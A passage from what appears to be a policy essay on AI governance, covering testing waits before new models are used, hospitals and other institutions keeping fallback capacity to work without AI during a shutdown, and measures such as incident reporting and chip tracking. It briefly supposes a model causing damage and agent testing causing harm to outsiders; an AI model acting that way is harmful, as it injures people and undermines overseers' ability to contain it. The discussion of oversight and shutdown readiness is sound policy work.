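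The rule would also make it harder to avoid a wait through a series of small improvements, because it compares each model with the last one that completed its wait. In an emergency, an auditor could allow early use of a particular version, for example to repair damage another model was causing.

A testing period keeps useful models out of use, including ones that could help find security flaws. A more serious weakness is that testing an agent can itself cause harm, as Hugging Face found. The testing period therefore protects outsiders only if the company can contain the model and staff will stop the test at the first serious alert.

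### Keeping people able to work without AI

A government with the legal authority to shut down an AI system may still not dare to do so if hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. Fallback capacity, meaning the people, equipment and records needed to work without AI, makes a shutdown a realistic option. This capacity would be less necessary under a halt like the one in MIRI's draft, which lets people keep using existing models. But it would be essential if those models were the danger, or if governments had to turn off the chips because inspectors could not monitor them.

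A hospital could start by deciding which services must continue during an AI shutdown, such as emergency surgery and the supply of medicines. It would keep the records for those services in a form that staff could read without AI, and make sure that enough staff knew how to do the work themselves. Then it would switch the AI off for a planned shift and see what went wrong.

Institutions have acted before to keep old skills in case new technology fails. The US Naval Academy began teaching navigation by the stars again in 2015, partly because an attack might disable satellite navigation. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after finding an increase in manual flying errors.

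Staff can practice working without AI with only a modest loss of output. If AI doubles what they can do in a shift and they work one shift in 20 without it, total output falls by 2.5 percent. But difficult skills may need much more practice than that, according to Park and colleagues' speculative model of dependence on AI.

A hospital that uses AI to treat twice as many patients may be unable to treat them all without it, even if its doctors have kept up their skills through practice. Fallback plans therefore have to protect the most important services rather than try to keep everything running as normal. Commercial pressure is likely to weaken these plans, because spare staff and old equipment look wasteful in years without an emergency. Regulators could counter this by requiring regular exercises, as many already do for fires and power cuts.

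### Measures that different views could accept

People who want a ban, people who expect many upheavals and people who expect institutions to adapt could all support better information about what AI companies are doing. Reports of serious incidents, audits of safety practices and protection for whistleblowers are useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, already support several such measures. Fallback plans fit their emphasis on resilience even better and would also help in an ordinary cyberattack.

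Securing model weights, researching verification and setting up a working incident channel between the United States and China should also be widely acceptable. None of these requires agreement on when superintelligence will arrive, and governments could abandon them later with little loss.

Chip tracking is more divisive. Supporters of a halt consider it essential. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants American companies to keep their lead over China and supports three bills on chips. One is the Chip Security Act, whose 2025 version would have required exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. People who favour open access may suspect that tracking is a first step towards deciding who can use AI. A compromise could begin with sales records for large clusters, exempt small buyers and require a new vote before officials used the records to restrict anyone.

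A wait of 60 to 90 days might also attract broad support, because it would not stop hospitals or businesses from using AI. Many people who want a ban would accept the wait only as a first step. Agreement is much less likely on low limits for training, restrictions on research or a ban on publishing weights, since anyone who thinks the danger is remote would see each as a large sacrifice.
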